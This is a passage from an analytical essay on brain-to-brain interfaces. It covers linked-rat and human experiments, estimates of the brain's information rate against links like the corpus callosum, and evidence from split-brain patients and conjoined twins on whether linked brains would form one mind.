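Some devices send signals into the nervous system very well. Cochlear implants let many deaf people follow speech by stimulating the nerve from the ear. But they work where sound normally enters the nervous system, and the brain can treat the result as a new kind of hearing. Beliefs and plans have no such entry point. Implants in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, give cruder results. Angle describes implants for blind people that can produce about a hundred tiny flashes of light, which are much less useful to them than a spoken description of the room.

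A decoder only has to find a pattern of brain activity that goes with an intention, and with enough examples it can do this without anyone understanding the brain's code. Writing to the brain is harder because the device has to create a pattern that the brain can use. Current from an electrode excites nearby cells, including ones that normally do different things. Jiang lists further limits on stimulating many places at once. Even so, touch signals sent into the cortex have helped people control robotic arms.

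Even perfect stimulation would not make one person's brain activity meaningful in another person's brain. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern from one pianist's cortex into someone else's. The first pianist's hands, muscles, senses and past practice shaped that pattern, but it would have to suit the second person's. He confines this argument to bodily skills and leaves open whether a device could write facts or concepts into a brain. Facts probably raise a similar problem, because two people who both know that Paris is in France may store it in different cells.

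Some companies hope to replace electrodes. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, plans to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound. Science Corporation is working on implants that contain living neurons, which would grow into the brain and form connections there. In principle, these neurons could reach many brain cells without a wire for each and carry signals both ways. Both companies' approaches are much less developed than electrodes.

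### Linked rats and monkeys

A brain-to-brain interface reads a signal from one brain and delivers it to another, usually through a computer. *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information* (Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues, 2013) describes one that linked pairs of rats. The first rat saw a light above one of two levers and pressed that lever for water. A computer counted spikes in the first rat's motor cortex, compared the count with an average from earlier trials, and converted the difference into electrical pulses delivered to the second rat's motor cortex. The second rat, which had no light to guide it, chose the same lever 64 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Its score fell to chance when the researchers unplugged the cable.

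In another version, the first rat used its whiskers to judge whether an opening was narrow or wide, and the second rat was right 62 per cent of the time. The score was the same when the first rat was in Brazil and the second in the United States.

We can work out how little information this is. If both options are equally likely and the errors fall evenly between them, a receiver that is right with probability p gains

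I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per trial. A perfect receiver gains one bit and a guessing one gains nothing. At 64 per cent, the gain is about 0.06 bits, so the rats needed about 17 trials to pass one bit's worth of information. The second rat took about 14 seconds to respond each time, which makes nearly four minutes per bit.

The stimulation caused much of this loss. Before linking any rats, the researchers trained the receivers to press one lever when they felt a train of pulses and the other when they felt a single pulse. Even with these clean, artificial signals, the receivers were right only 79 per cent of the time, while the senders scored about 96 per cent on their own task. The training also means that the receiver was responding to a cue it had already learned, and didn't need to receive the sender's intention.

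Pais-Vieira and colleagues argued that linking the rats created a more complex system, because the animals changed their behavior when paired. In the lever task, the first rat got extra water whenever the second chose correctly, and it responded faster after the second rat made a mistake (about 15 seconds instead of 21). But the brain link ran only one way, so the first rat learned of the mistake by not getting the extra water. Neuroscientists quoted in The Scientist's *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Rats* saw the study as a combination of two established methods, reading brain activity and stimulating the brain.

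A further test comes closer to shared sensation. While a machine moved bars against the first rat's whiskers, neurons in the touch area of the second rat's brain responded, and activity at 28 of 44 recording sites differed between "narrow" and "wide". Many sites in the same area also responded when the machine touched the second rat's own whiskers. The same patch of brain can therefore handle both kinds of signal, but the test doesn't show whether the second rat felt anything like a touch on its whiskers.

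In *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015) connected up to four rats in what they called a Brainet. In the first task, the rats all received the same pulses and earned water if their brain activity then rose and fell together. They managed this in 58 per cent of trials, against 46 per cent beforehand. No neural information passed between the rats in this task, so they were closer to a synchronised group than to a joined mind.

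In another task, a computer combined recordings from all the rats to tell which of two pulse patterns they had received. The group scored 74 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for individual rats. Averaging four people's guesses has the same effect because their errors cancel out, and the people don't need to be connected.

Information passed from rat to rat in a memory task. A computer stimulated the first rat with one of two patterns, decoded the pattern from its brain activity, and sent the matching pattern to a second rat, then to a third, and finally back to the first. All four steps in a row succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent by chance. If every step was equally reliable, each was about 77 per cent accurate. But at each step the computer reduced the rat's brain activity to one of two labels and sent a standard pattern for that label, so nothing else in that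 activity reached the next rat.

In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (2015), Ramakrishnan and colleagues had monkeys jointly move a virtual arm with their brain signals. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a review, describes three arrangements. In one, a computer added two monkeys' signals together, which reduced the noise. In another, one monkey controlled the arm's horizontal position and the other its vertical position, and each monkey's brain came to respond less to the direction it didn't control. The third used three monkeys, each with half the control over two of the arm's three dimensions, according to the Nicolelis Lab, which ran the study. The 2015 paper's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Brain-to-Brain Networks Established in Rodents and Primates*, concludes that primate brains can be integrated into a Brainet that adapts to a common goal. The monkeys cooperated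 through their brain signals, but those signals went to the arm, not into one another's brains. Their increasing specialisation also looks more like teamwork than merging.

### Links between people

Researchers have mostly linked people's brains with equipment outside the skull, using EEG to record activity in one brain and TMS to stimulate another. Rao and colleagues (2014), in *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, had pairs of people play a computer game in which a cannon defends a city from rockets. Only the sender could see the game, and the receiver, about a mile away, had the only touchpad for firing the cannon. Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues (2014), in *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, sent the greetings "hola" and "ciao" in binary at about two bits a minute. Stocco, Prat and colleagues (2015), in *Playing 20 Questions with the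 Mind*, had one person guess what another was thinking of by asking yes-or-no questions. *BrainNet* (2019) connected three people, two of whom advised the third on whether to rotate a falling block in a game like Tetris.

| Experiment | What the sender did | What reached the receiver | Most information per signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* | Imagined a movement in order to fire | A pulse that moved the receiver's hand | 1 bit |
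| Grau and colleagues | Selected a 1 or a 0 | A flash of light, or none | 1 bit |
| Stocco and colleagues | Answered yes or no | A flash of light, or none | 1 bit |
| *BrainNet* | Decided whether to rotate the block | A flash of light, or none, for each of two senders | 1 bit from each sender |

In the question game, each answer could take up to 20 seconds. At that pace, the rate would be 0.05 bits per second even if every answer arrived correctly. BrainNet's groups made the right decision about 81 per cent of the time, or about 0.3 bits per block by the formula above. A second round let the senders see the receiver's choice and correct it.

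None of these receivers got a thought from a sender. As with the marks in Otto's notebook, a flash of light means "rotate" only because people have agreed that it does. In the cannon game, the pulse moved the receiver's hand directly, so no code was needed. But the receiver got only the effect of the sender's decision, and couldn't have known from the movement why it was time to fire.

Later experiments have mostly changed which species are connected and where the signal is delivered. *Human Mind Control of Rat Cyborg’s Continuous Locomotion with Wireless Brain-to-Brain Interface* (2019) let a person steer a rat. *A Brain to Spine Interface for Transferring Artificial Sensory Information* (2020) repeated the choice between narrow and wide, but delivered the signal to the second rat's spinal cord. In *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* (2021), researchers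 recorded a guinea pig's neural responses to spoken words and played them to people through cochlear implants. The listeners picked the right word out of four somewhat more often than chance. The signal was richer than a flash and needed no agreed code, because the implant delivered it through hearing, which the listeners already used for speech.

In the experiment that sounds most like sharing a memory, Deadwyler and colleagues recorded activity from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in rats performing a short-term memory task. They delivered this activity to untrained rats, which then did better at the task, according to the summary in *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*. Something useful clearly got across, but the improvement does not show that the untrained rats remembered anything that had happened to the first group.

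At present, the fastest way to send a sentence from one brain to another is to put an implant only in the speaker. If Neuralink's participant says something, a friend can hear it or read it on a screen. Adding a device to write the sentence into the friend's brain would make the exchange more than a hundred times slower.

### Ten bits per second

A better device might not help people express themselves much faster. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. This figure is the basis for roon's argument that a slow brain would hold back a fast machine.

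They count how many different actions a person could choose in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. For example, an expert typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, which at five characters to a word is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. Hitting a key harder, or blinking, adds nothing because the text comes out the same. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and 1,000 possibilities amount to about 10 bits.

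Finger speed doesn't seem to be what limits how fast people process information, because they also take it in slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder memorised the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. He spent about as long studying the cube as solving it. A memory champion who learned the order of 52 cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and another who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits per second.

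The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, while a whole person's output is about 10. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about 100 million times more information than a person acts on, and say that nobody has explained why. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person, so noisy neurons are not a good explanation. Part of the answer may be that people follow only one line of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest that this is because the earliest brains evolved to steer an animal through water towards food, and an animal can move in only one direction at a time.

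Musk has said that people need a high-bandwidth link to AI because communicating through their fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". They argue that people could think any of about a thousand things in the next second and mistake this for thinking all of them at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he might as well use a telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, quoted in Scientific American, thinks neural engineering may never get past this limit. Speech implants haven't tested the prediction yet because they are still slower than talking. A user who kept up 100 bits per second of deliberate, unpredictable output would refute it.

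### Is the figure too low?

Ten bits per second is a rough figure even by Zheng and Meister's own account. The measurements in their table range from about 5 bits per second to 50, with reading at 28 to 45 and recognising objects at 30 to 50. They list speech at 39 but estimate 13 for someone narrating a presentation. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), a paper comparing human and animal communication, explains much of this difference. Speech carries about 39 bits per second if we count its sounds and about 13 if we count its words. Even 50 bits per second is far below what the senses take in.

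A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out what people do without thinking. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information* (2025), but he noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Angle offers a calculation. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, and we check them ten times a second, describing a person's posture takes

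14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This overstates the case. A knee is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second earlier, so most of the description is predictable. Still, Sauerbrei seems right that the brain does a lot of work to keep someone upright, and that Zheng and Meister's method doesn't count it.

Zheng and Meister do discuss unconscious learning. Scientists have raised kittens among vertical stripes, so that the kittens saw lines within a range of only about 40 degrees instead of 180. This changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens had learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The calculation is a good argument against the idea that the brain unconsciously stores everything it sees, but it doesn't cover the moment-to-moment control of the body.

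Jiang accepts the measurements but points out that they all come from people acting through bodies. Plans or meanings might form faster in the brain than anyone can express them, and how much faster is an open question. He thinks large gains in speed are unlikely, since the brain evolved to control muscles that move at a certain pace. The speedcubing result also counts against much faster thought inside the brain, because the competitors were slow even before they had to move.

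Angle's strongest objection is that people experience more than the decisions they make. He imagines a game in which the player shoots a basketball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. The player makes a one-bit decision for each picture, but also sees the picture, feels the ball and watches it fly. Zheng and Meister would reply that people overestimate how much detail they see, but the experience still plainly contains more than "left" or "right".

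The 10-bit limit affects some kinds of sharing between linked minds more than others. Two people could reach a good deal of rational unity over a slow link, since couples agree on plans by talking. Sharing the experience of the basketball game would require a faster link, perhaps a much faster one. The limit on deliberate expression might not apply to a link that joined two brains at an earlier stage than speech, because neither person would have to decide what to say.

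### Comparison with the links inside one brain

The corpus callosum helps the two halves of a brain work as one mind, so it gives an idea of how much information a similar link between brains might have to carry. It has about 200 million axons, the long fibres that carry spikes from one neuron to another. If each carries one bit per second, the total is 200 million bits per second.

If a word takes six characters, counting the space, and each character carries one bit, the speech implant's 75 words a minute is 75 × 6 ÷ 60, or 7.5 bits per second.

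| Connection | Bits per second | Relative to the speech implant |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers between two people, at 20 seconds each | 0.05 | 1/150 |
| Neuralink speech implant | 7.5 | 1 |
| Human behaviour, in Zheng and Meister's estimate | About 10 | 1.3 |
| Vinge's slow link | 100 | 13 |
| Vinge's fast link | 1 million | 130,000 |
| Corpus callosum | 200 million | 27 million |

Changing the assumptions for the implant makes little difference. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* puts English at 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter, and the upper figure would raise the implant's rate to about 11 bits per second. Using five characters per word, as Zheng and Meister do, would instead lower the rate to about 6, and correcting for errors would lower it slightly further.

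The assumption that each axon carries one bit per second matters more. Zheng and Meister give 10 bits per second for a neuron in the cortex, which would make the callosum about 270 million times faster than the implant. But many axons may carry overlapping information, which would reduce the total. The true ratio could easily be ten times larger or smaller than 27 million, though even the smaller figure would make the callosum about 2.7 million times faster.

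The comparison is also unfair to the implant, because its 7.5 bits are what remains after a decoder has turned a large amount of neural activity into words, whereas the figure for the callosum is a count of raw signals that may not mean much individually. If raw signals were counted on both sides, an implant that recorded from 1,000 neurons, at one bit per second each, would collect 1,000 bits per second, and the callosum would be 200,000 times faster. That gap is still very large, but it is over a hundred times smaller than 27 million.

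Vinge was right that a slow link could do a lot of good, and it can be even slower than he thought. People have regained useful speech with less than a tenth of his 100 bits per second. His million-bit link was for the optic nerve, which has about a million axons, so his figure amounts to one bit per second per axon. Zheng and Meister put the nerve's maximum at about 100 million bits per second. No current implant comes close to even one million.

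An ordinary internet connection could carry the traffic between two brains if engineers could get it out of one and into the other. Zimmer (2024), writing in The New York Times, gives the download speed of a typical American home as about 262 million bits per second, which is more than the estimate for the corpus callosum. Starting from 1,000 neurons, engineers would have to double the number of connections about ten times to reach Vinge's million, and nearly eighteen times to match the callosum. Both brains would need that many connections, and the connections would have to write signals as well as read them.

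## Would closely linked brains form one mind?

If a fast enough link connected two people's brains, they might remain separate people who understood each other very well, or they might become a single mind. Nobody has built such a link. The closest evidence comes from patients who have had surgery to disconnect the two halves of their brains, and from twin sisters in Canada born with their brains joined.

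### Three ways to join brains

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe step by step how a merger might happen. Once it was complete, anything that one person could consciously recall would be available to the other. Their example is an economist who merges with a physicist. A pattern in economics might match one in physics, but only someone who knew both subjects deeply would notice. If the two merely talked, each would have to guess which parts of their own knowledge the other could use.

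The simplest route is to connect the brains directly, much as the corpus callosum connects the two halves of one brain. Sotala and Valpola think this would take at least millions of connections. Another route uses an exocortex, a hypothetical artificial extension of the brain that works with it as closely as the brain's own parts work together. Each person would get used to their own exocortex before engineers connected the two devices. The third route is uploading, or running a detailed copy of a brain as software. If copies of Albert's and Bob's brains ran on the same computer, connecting a neuron in Albert's to one in Bob's might be no different from connecting two neurons in Albert's.

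Sotala and Valpola expect the exocortex to arrive before uploading, because medical implants already need smaller and more numerous connectors, and somebody will pay to develop them even if nobody wants to merge minds.

### How the parts would learn to work together

Their mechanism starts from the idea that all areas of the cortex process information in much the same way. When surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes of young animals to the area that normally handles sound, it learned to process vision. Adults can also learn to see, to a limited extent, through a device that turns images into tickling patterns on the tongue. If one basic method can handle any kind of signal, engineers would only need to copy that method to build an exocortex, and the brain could learn to use its signals.

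A model called biased competition explains why the brain and the exocortex would pay attention to the same things. In this model, each area of the cortex could represent several things at any moment, and signals from other areas bias it towards one of them. Because the areas all influence one another, they tend to represent the same object.

A made-up example shows how this could work between two people. Suppose that brains A and B both hear a voice and an alarm. A's own signals support the voice with a strength of 6 and the alarm with 4, while B's support the voice with 3 and the alarm with 7. Each brain also receives the other's signals, multiplied by the strength of the link, w. Then:

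A's support for the voice = 6 + 3w

A's support for the alarm = 4 + 7w

A listens to the alarm once the link strength, w, is greater than 0.5. At 0.4, A listens to the voice and B to the alarm, but at 0.6 both listen to the alarm. A slightly stronger link can therefore change what a person attends to.

Any merging would take time, because each brain area has to learn from experience what the signals from another area mean. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain and an exocortex to need at least days to grow together, and more likely months or years. They also think the cortex is good at moving memories around. Some mammals sleep with one half of the brain at a time, and the half that slept can recall what happened only after both halves have been awake together. An exocortex might pick up memories in a similar way. If exocortices had a standard interface, strangers could link them quickly, as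 two people who have learned the same language can talk when they first meet.

### One stream of attention or several?

Sotala and Valpola expect two directly linked brains to form a mind with one stream of attention, because the brains would compete until both attended to the same object. Disconnecting them might restore two minds, each without access to the other's knowledge. To keep any of that knowledge, they would have to transfer it while still connected.

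An exocortex could allow several streams by keeping the short-lived activity of each one separate, so that they didn't interfere, while storing everything learned in the same set of connections. Each stream could then deal with a different subject and still draw on what the others had learned. The number of streams would depend on what passed between the parts and how much. If two exocortices exchanged all their moment-to-moment activity, the usual competition would presumably start again and leave one stream.

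It is unclear whether anyone could build this. A language model handles many conversations at once with a single set of connection strengths, but those strengths normally stay fixed during the conversations. In Sotala and Valpola's design, every stream would keep changing the shared strengths, so one stream's learning might damage another's.

Their other assumptions also have weak points. Even if all cortex uses the same method, two brains will store different things in different cells, as Jiang's example of the two pianists suggests. Much of the evidence for flexibility comes from young animals, and Sotala and Valpola accept that an adult who loses the area for colour vision may never see colour again. They describe the remaining work on connections as "merely one of scaling up and improving current techniques", but writing to the brain is still far cruder than reading from it.

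The weakest step in Sotala and Valpola's argument is the one from attention to experience. Biased competition explains how the parts of a brain come to focus on the same thing, and Sotala and Valpola say they make no claim about why brain activity produces experience. Yet they conclude that a direct link between two brains would leave one conscious process. Two people in a cinema can attend to the same face without becoming one viewer. Unlike a cinema, the link would make each person's attention depend on the other's, but more argument is needed to show that this would leave only one conscious process. Their evidence is what happens when a link disappears.

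### Patients with a split brain

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to control severe epilepsy. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others began testing the effects in the early 1960s. They used the fact that each half of the brain processes what is on the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, while speech usually depends on the left half.

Split-brain patients could name an object shown on their right. When it appeared on their left, they often reported seeing nothing, yet could pick it out with the left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, who saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't explain why. In another test, researchers showed a digit to Joe's right hemisphere. He guessed numbers aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he reached the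 right one. One mind seemed to be giving hints to another, although a single mind that knew the digit but couldn't find the word might have behaved the same way.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two halves of a patient's brain fail to combine two words. The patient sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right, says "dog", and draws a fire with the left hand, but never comes up with the idea of a hot dog.

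Outside the laboratory, these patients behave much like anyone else and report feeling unchanged. *Hemispheric disparity theory* lists three claims that can't all be true: each person has one mind produced by one integrated brain, a split brain produces two separate experiences, and the patients' experience is largely unified. Sperry doubted the last claim. The paper rejects the first and argues that the mind's unity is only apparent, even in people with an intact brain. If so, neither person would have a truly unified mind before their brains were joined, and joining them would not create one.

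### One mind or two?

Patients keep some abilities after the operation. De Haan and colleagues report that patients can tell whether two tilted lines on opposite sides of their visual field would meet if extended, and whether two flashing dots look like one moving dot. They can also report where a flash appeared, anywhere in the visual field, by speaking or with either hand. But they usually can't compare the shapes of two objects on opposite sides.

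In *Split brain* (2017), a study of two patients, the psychologist Yair Pinto and others used such findings to challenge the idea of two minds. The patients could not compare objects on opposite sides of the visual field, but they could respond to objects on either side with either hand or in words. One of them was better at matching pictures shown on the left and at naming pictures shown on the right, no matter how he responded. Pinto's group concluded that the patients had divided perception but undivided consciousness.

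Other researchers explain these results without assuming that the patient has a single mind. Some pathways deep in the brain survive the operation, and each half has some control over the arm on its own side. The halves may also signal each other through small movements of the eyes or face, a process called cross-cueing. Patients have had years to learn to do this, perhaps without knowing it.

*Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) reports two further experiments with a patient called DDC. In one, he saw two shapes for 0.12 seconds and said whether they were the same. He did well when both shapes were on the same side, but no better than chance when they were on opposite sides. Yet he was highly confident in 52 per cent of his opposite-side answers, compared with 21 per cent of his same-side answers. He also said that the opposite-side trials felt easier.

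In the second experiment, DDC saw a circle or a square, and then either an X or a question mark. If he saw a question mark, he had to name the earlier shape. When the shape and the symbol after it appeared on opposite sides, he was right 69 per cent of the time, at least as often as when they appeared on the same side. Pinto and colleagues conclude that automatic processes are split while conscious, deliberate ones remain unified.

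They also call DDC's memory of the shape "almost perfect", which is too generous, because someone who recognised the question mark but had forgotten the shape could still have guessed right half the time. Pinto and colleagues argue that cross-cueing can carry only about one bit, too little for most of the tasks in the 2017 study. But telling a circle from a square takes just one bit, so this doesn't rule out cross-cueing here. They add that DDC would have noticed himself cross-cueing, although the first experiment showed that he could be badly wrong about what he was doing.

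Bekir and colleagues found the classic pattern in three new patients with a complete cut. When the researchers touched a finger on one hand, the patients indicated the place with the same hand in 36 of 38 trials. When they had to show the matching place on the other hand, they succeeded in only 7 of 41. One woman insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, although she could use that hand to show exactly where the researchers had touched it.

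These results are evidence that information no longer crosses freely, but they don't show how many conscious subjects there are. De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides of the dispute, agree that the evidence isn't yet enough to settle the question. They propose asking a patient to choose secretly among four options and imagine the activity assigned to that choice. A brain scanner could then read the choice from each half separately. Two independent minds choosing at random would agree about a quarter of the time, so unrelated choices over many trials would be strong evidence against a single mind. Constant agreement would be harder to interpret, since two minds might be communicating through the surviving pathways.

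### What one centimetre can do

Bekir and colleagues' most surprising patient was a man they call BT. His surgeon had left about one centimetre of the corpus callosum in place, at the back, where the fibres mainly carry visual signals. The researchers expected him to be able to compare things he saw but not things he touched. But he passed every test, including all ten trials that required him to match a touch on one hand with the other. A companion brain-scan study, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, also found that this remnant could keep the two halves of the brain fully integrated.

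Bekir and colleagues suggest that the brain can reorganise itself and work as before if it keeps some minimum number of fibres, but that with fewer, its halves become functionally disconnected. Another patient who kept only this part of the corpus callosum did show some disconnection, perhaps because he had kept less of it.

Recovery time may matter too. BT had nearly six years before the researchers tested him, whereas the three patients with complete cuts had between six months and three years. Some earlier patients with similar remnants failed certain tests within months of surgery. But time alone doesn't seem to be enough, because DDC still couldn't compare shapes many years after his operation. BT is also only one person, and the tests were short. Nobody tested him soon after surgery, so he may never have had the problem.

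If BT's case is typical, it supports Sotala and Valpola, because two brains might need far fewer connections than the 200 million in a corpus callosum to work together. However, the halves of BT's brain had already worked as one for 22 years before his operation. Two strangers would have to learn from the beginning what each other's signals meant.

### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in 2006, come closest to being two people with linked brains. According to The Walrus' *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self*, their skulls are joined into one, which holds four brain hemispheres. A thin band of tissue appears to connect their thalami, the hubs deep in the brain that pass on signals from nearly all the senses.

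For *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?*, Dominus (2011) spent five days with the family when the girls were four. When one drank quickly, the other put a hand to her own body and said "Whoa!" Dominus saw each girl name toys that only her sister could see, and point to where someone was touching her sister. At other times the girls failed at such tasks.

Their neurosurgeon had run one clinical test of their vision, when they were two. The surgeon covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. The back of Krista's brain, which handles vision, responded strongly, and the test also worked with the girls' roles reversed. According to the surgeon, the signal divides when it reaches one girl's thalamus, and part of it crosses into her sister's brain and continues to the visual cortex there.

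Nobody published those results. In a later check, a neurologist gave Tatiana a toy turkey that Krista couldn't see and asked Krista what it was. She answered, "Robin?" The neurologist was impressed, but another neuroscientist suggested that Krista might have felt small movements that she associated with a toy bird.

Cochrane (2020), in *A case of shared consciousness*, still found no thorough scientific report on the twins and had to rely on newspapers and television documentaries. Such accounts can be unreliable even about simple things. Dominus writes that Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't, while Cochrane reports the reverse.

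With that caution, the documentaries suggest the girls share a good deal. Each can apparently move some of her sister's limbs. They cry together when one is hurt, and their mother has never seen one happy without the other. But when they fell while sledging and Tatiana hurt herself, Krista said she had felt it but it hadn't hurt her. At four, each said, "I am just me." They have different tastes, they sometimes fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake.

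The girls have also said they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests testing this by asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand, then say it at the same moment. Two people guessing independently would match about once in a thousand tries. Agreeing on a number would require about ten bits to pass between them, which would be hard to send through small movements.

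### Sharing an experience or having two copies

Cochrane thinks it very unlikely that the twins have a single, wholly unified consciousness. He considers instead that when someone strokes Krista's cheek, the girls might share one experience, or each might have her own experience of the same touch. Oxford University Press's blog calls the first possibility "mindmelding". Two people who shared an experience in this way could still differ in their overall consciousness, just as one note can be part of a major chord for one listener and a minor chord for another.

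It would be hard to distinguish these possibilities from what the twins say or do, since a good enough copy of a sensation would lead to the same answers. In principle, a scientist could try to change the quality of one girl's sensation without changing the other's. If that proved impossible, the sensation would be shared. But nobody can control a brain that precisely, and it would be wrong to experiment on the twins in this way.

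Cochrane argues that Krista and Tatiana probably share some experiences, especially pain. The brain doesn't seem to gather everything into one special place to make it conscious, so he thinks each part of an experience is located where the brain processes it. If Krista hurts her arm, her nervous system and thalamus do much of the processing before anything crosses to Tatiana. Both girls then draw on that same processing, so they share that part of the pain.

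The main objection is that pain may become conscious only through later activity, which takes place separately in each girl's cortex. Cochrane replies that the sensation may stay where it is even if the process that makes it conscious happens elsewhere. That is possible, but the surgeon describes a signal that divides and continues into both brains, which fits two experiences just as well as one shared experience. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a link can carry sensations between two people for years without making them one person.

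### What theories predict as the link gets wider

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, makes the most specific prediction. It ties consciousness to Φ (phi), a measure of how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. When systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Suppose brain A has a Φ of 10 and brain B a Φ of 8, and these values stay the same as engineers add connections between them. Under IIT, the two minds would remain separate until the Φ of the combined system exceeded 10, when a single mind would replace both.

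| Link | Φ of A | Φ of B | Φ of the pair | Conscious subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 0 | A and B |
| Narrow | 10 | 8 | 4 | A and B |
| Wide | 10 | 8 | 9 | A and B |
| Slightly wider | 10 | 8 | 10.1 | The pair only |

With the wide link, the pair has a higher Φ than B but a lower one than A. The rule excludes the pair because it overlaps with A, while B survives because it doesn't. Adding a few more fibres gives the pair the highest Φ of the three. Two conscious subjects then vanish and one appears, although the added fibres might hardly change what either body does. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who supports the theory, accepts a switch of this kind in *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019).

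Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, so engineers can't use the theory to decide when to stop adding fibres. But De Haan and colleagues point out that the theory predicts two subjects in a split brain, where each half is far more integrated than the whole. Good evidence that such patients have one mind would therefore count against the theory.

Global workspace theory predicts a different kind of change. In this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, speech and planning can use it. De Haan and colleagues think it also favours two minds in a split brain, because each half has its own frontal areas to broadcast information. The theory suggests that two people with linked brains wouldn't merge just because one received the other's sensations, since each brain could still run its own broadcast. The brains would form one mind if whatever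 either attended to became available throughout both. Some information might be shared this way before the rest, so the change could be gradual.

A third account, recurrent processing theory, allows a single mind to contain separate experiences that don't exchange information. For example, when people track moving objects on both sides of a screen, each half of the brain follows the objects on one side, yet the person seems to see the whole screen. On this view, a split-brain patient may have one mind that has trouble reporting what it sees. If so, the amount of information passing between two brains can't by itself determine how many minds they form.

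Some philosophers deny that there must always be a definite number of minds. In *Combining Minds* (2019), Luke Roelofs argues that conscious subjects can overlap and can be parts of larger subjects. Two linked people might then share some experiences but not others, and the pair might also be conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson (2023) imagine a being that falls somewhere between a close group and a single mind because its many bodies constantly exchange information. They think there may be no fact about whether it is one subject or several. De Haan and colleagues mention a similar proposal that a split brain might contain something like one and a half points of view.

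Being one and a half people is hard to imagine, but Cochrane cites a good reply from the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter, who notes that we can't imagine having two separate streams of consciousness either. An indeterminate number of subjects also fits the biology better than IIT's switch does, because engineers would add connections a few at a time and behaviour would probably change by degrees. BT's case is a reason for caution, since some abilities may depend on a threshold. Even if the ability to pass a test appears at a threshold, though, the number of subjects needn't change abruptly there.

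### Could a country be conscious?

If linked brains can form a conscious whole, a large group of people might already be one. Schwitzgebel argues for this in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialists think consciousness depends on how matter is organised, and most would accept that a very strange alien could be conscious. He imagines aliens whose brains are spread among detachable limbs that communicate by light, and others whose heads contain colonies of insects instead of neurons. If they behaved as intelligently as we do, denying that they had experiences would look like prejudice.

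The United States is also made of material parts that exchange huge amounts of information. It takes in news about its surroundings, keeps records of itself, pursues goals and responds to threats. If the first aliens can be conscious despite being spread out, and the second despite having living creatures as parts, a materialist needs some other reason to deny that the country is conscious. Schwitzgebel presents this more as a sign that any theory of consciousness will have strange results than as a reason to believe in a national mind.

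The exclusion rule in integrated information theory (IIT) implies that the country is not conscious, because each citizen is presumably far more integrated than the nation. Schwitzgebel finds such rules implausible. He argues that if tiny conscious creatures took over the work of some of your neurons, and you kept talking and acting as before, it would be odd for their presence to make you unconscious.

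The philosopher François Kammerer offers a more careful reply. He argues, roughly, that a group has no consciousness of its own if it behaves intelligently only because its members understand the group and their place in it. American foreign policy depends on officials who know what the United States is, but a brain's behaviour doesn't depend on its neurons understanding the brain. The distinction seems reasonable, though it is a rule about groups and doesn't explain consciousness. It would also allow for merged minds, because if a link between two people worked below the level of speech and deliberate choice, the pair's behaviour wouldn't depend on either person thinking about the pair.

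### Does bandwidth mark the edge of a self?

Vinge suggested that bandwidth might separate self from other. This has some support, since cutting the corpus callosum, the main link between the halves of the brain, leaves them unable to combine much of what they perceive.

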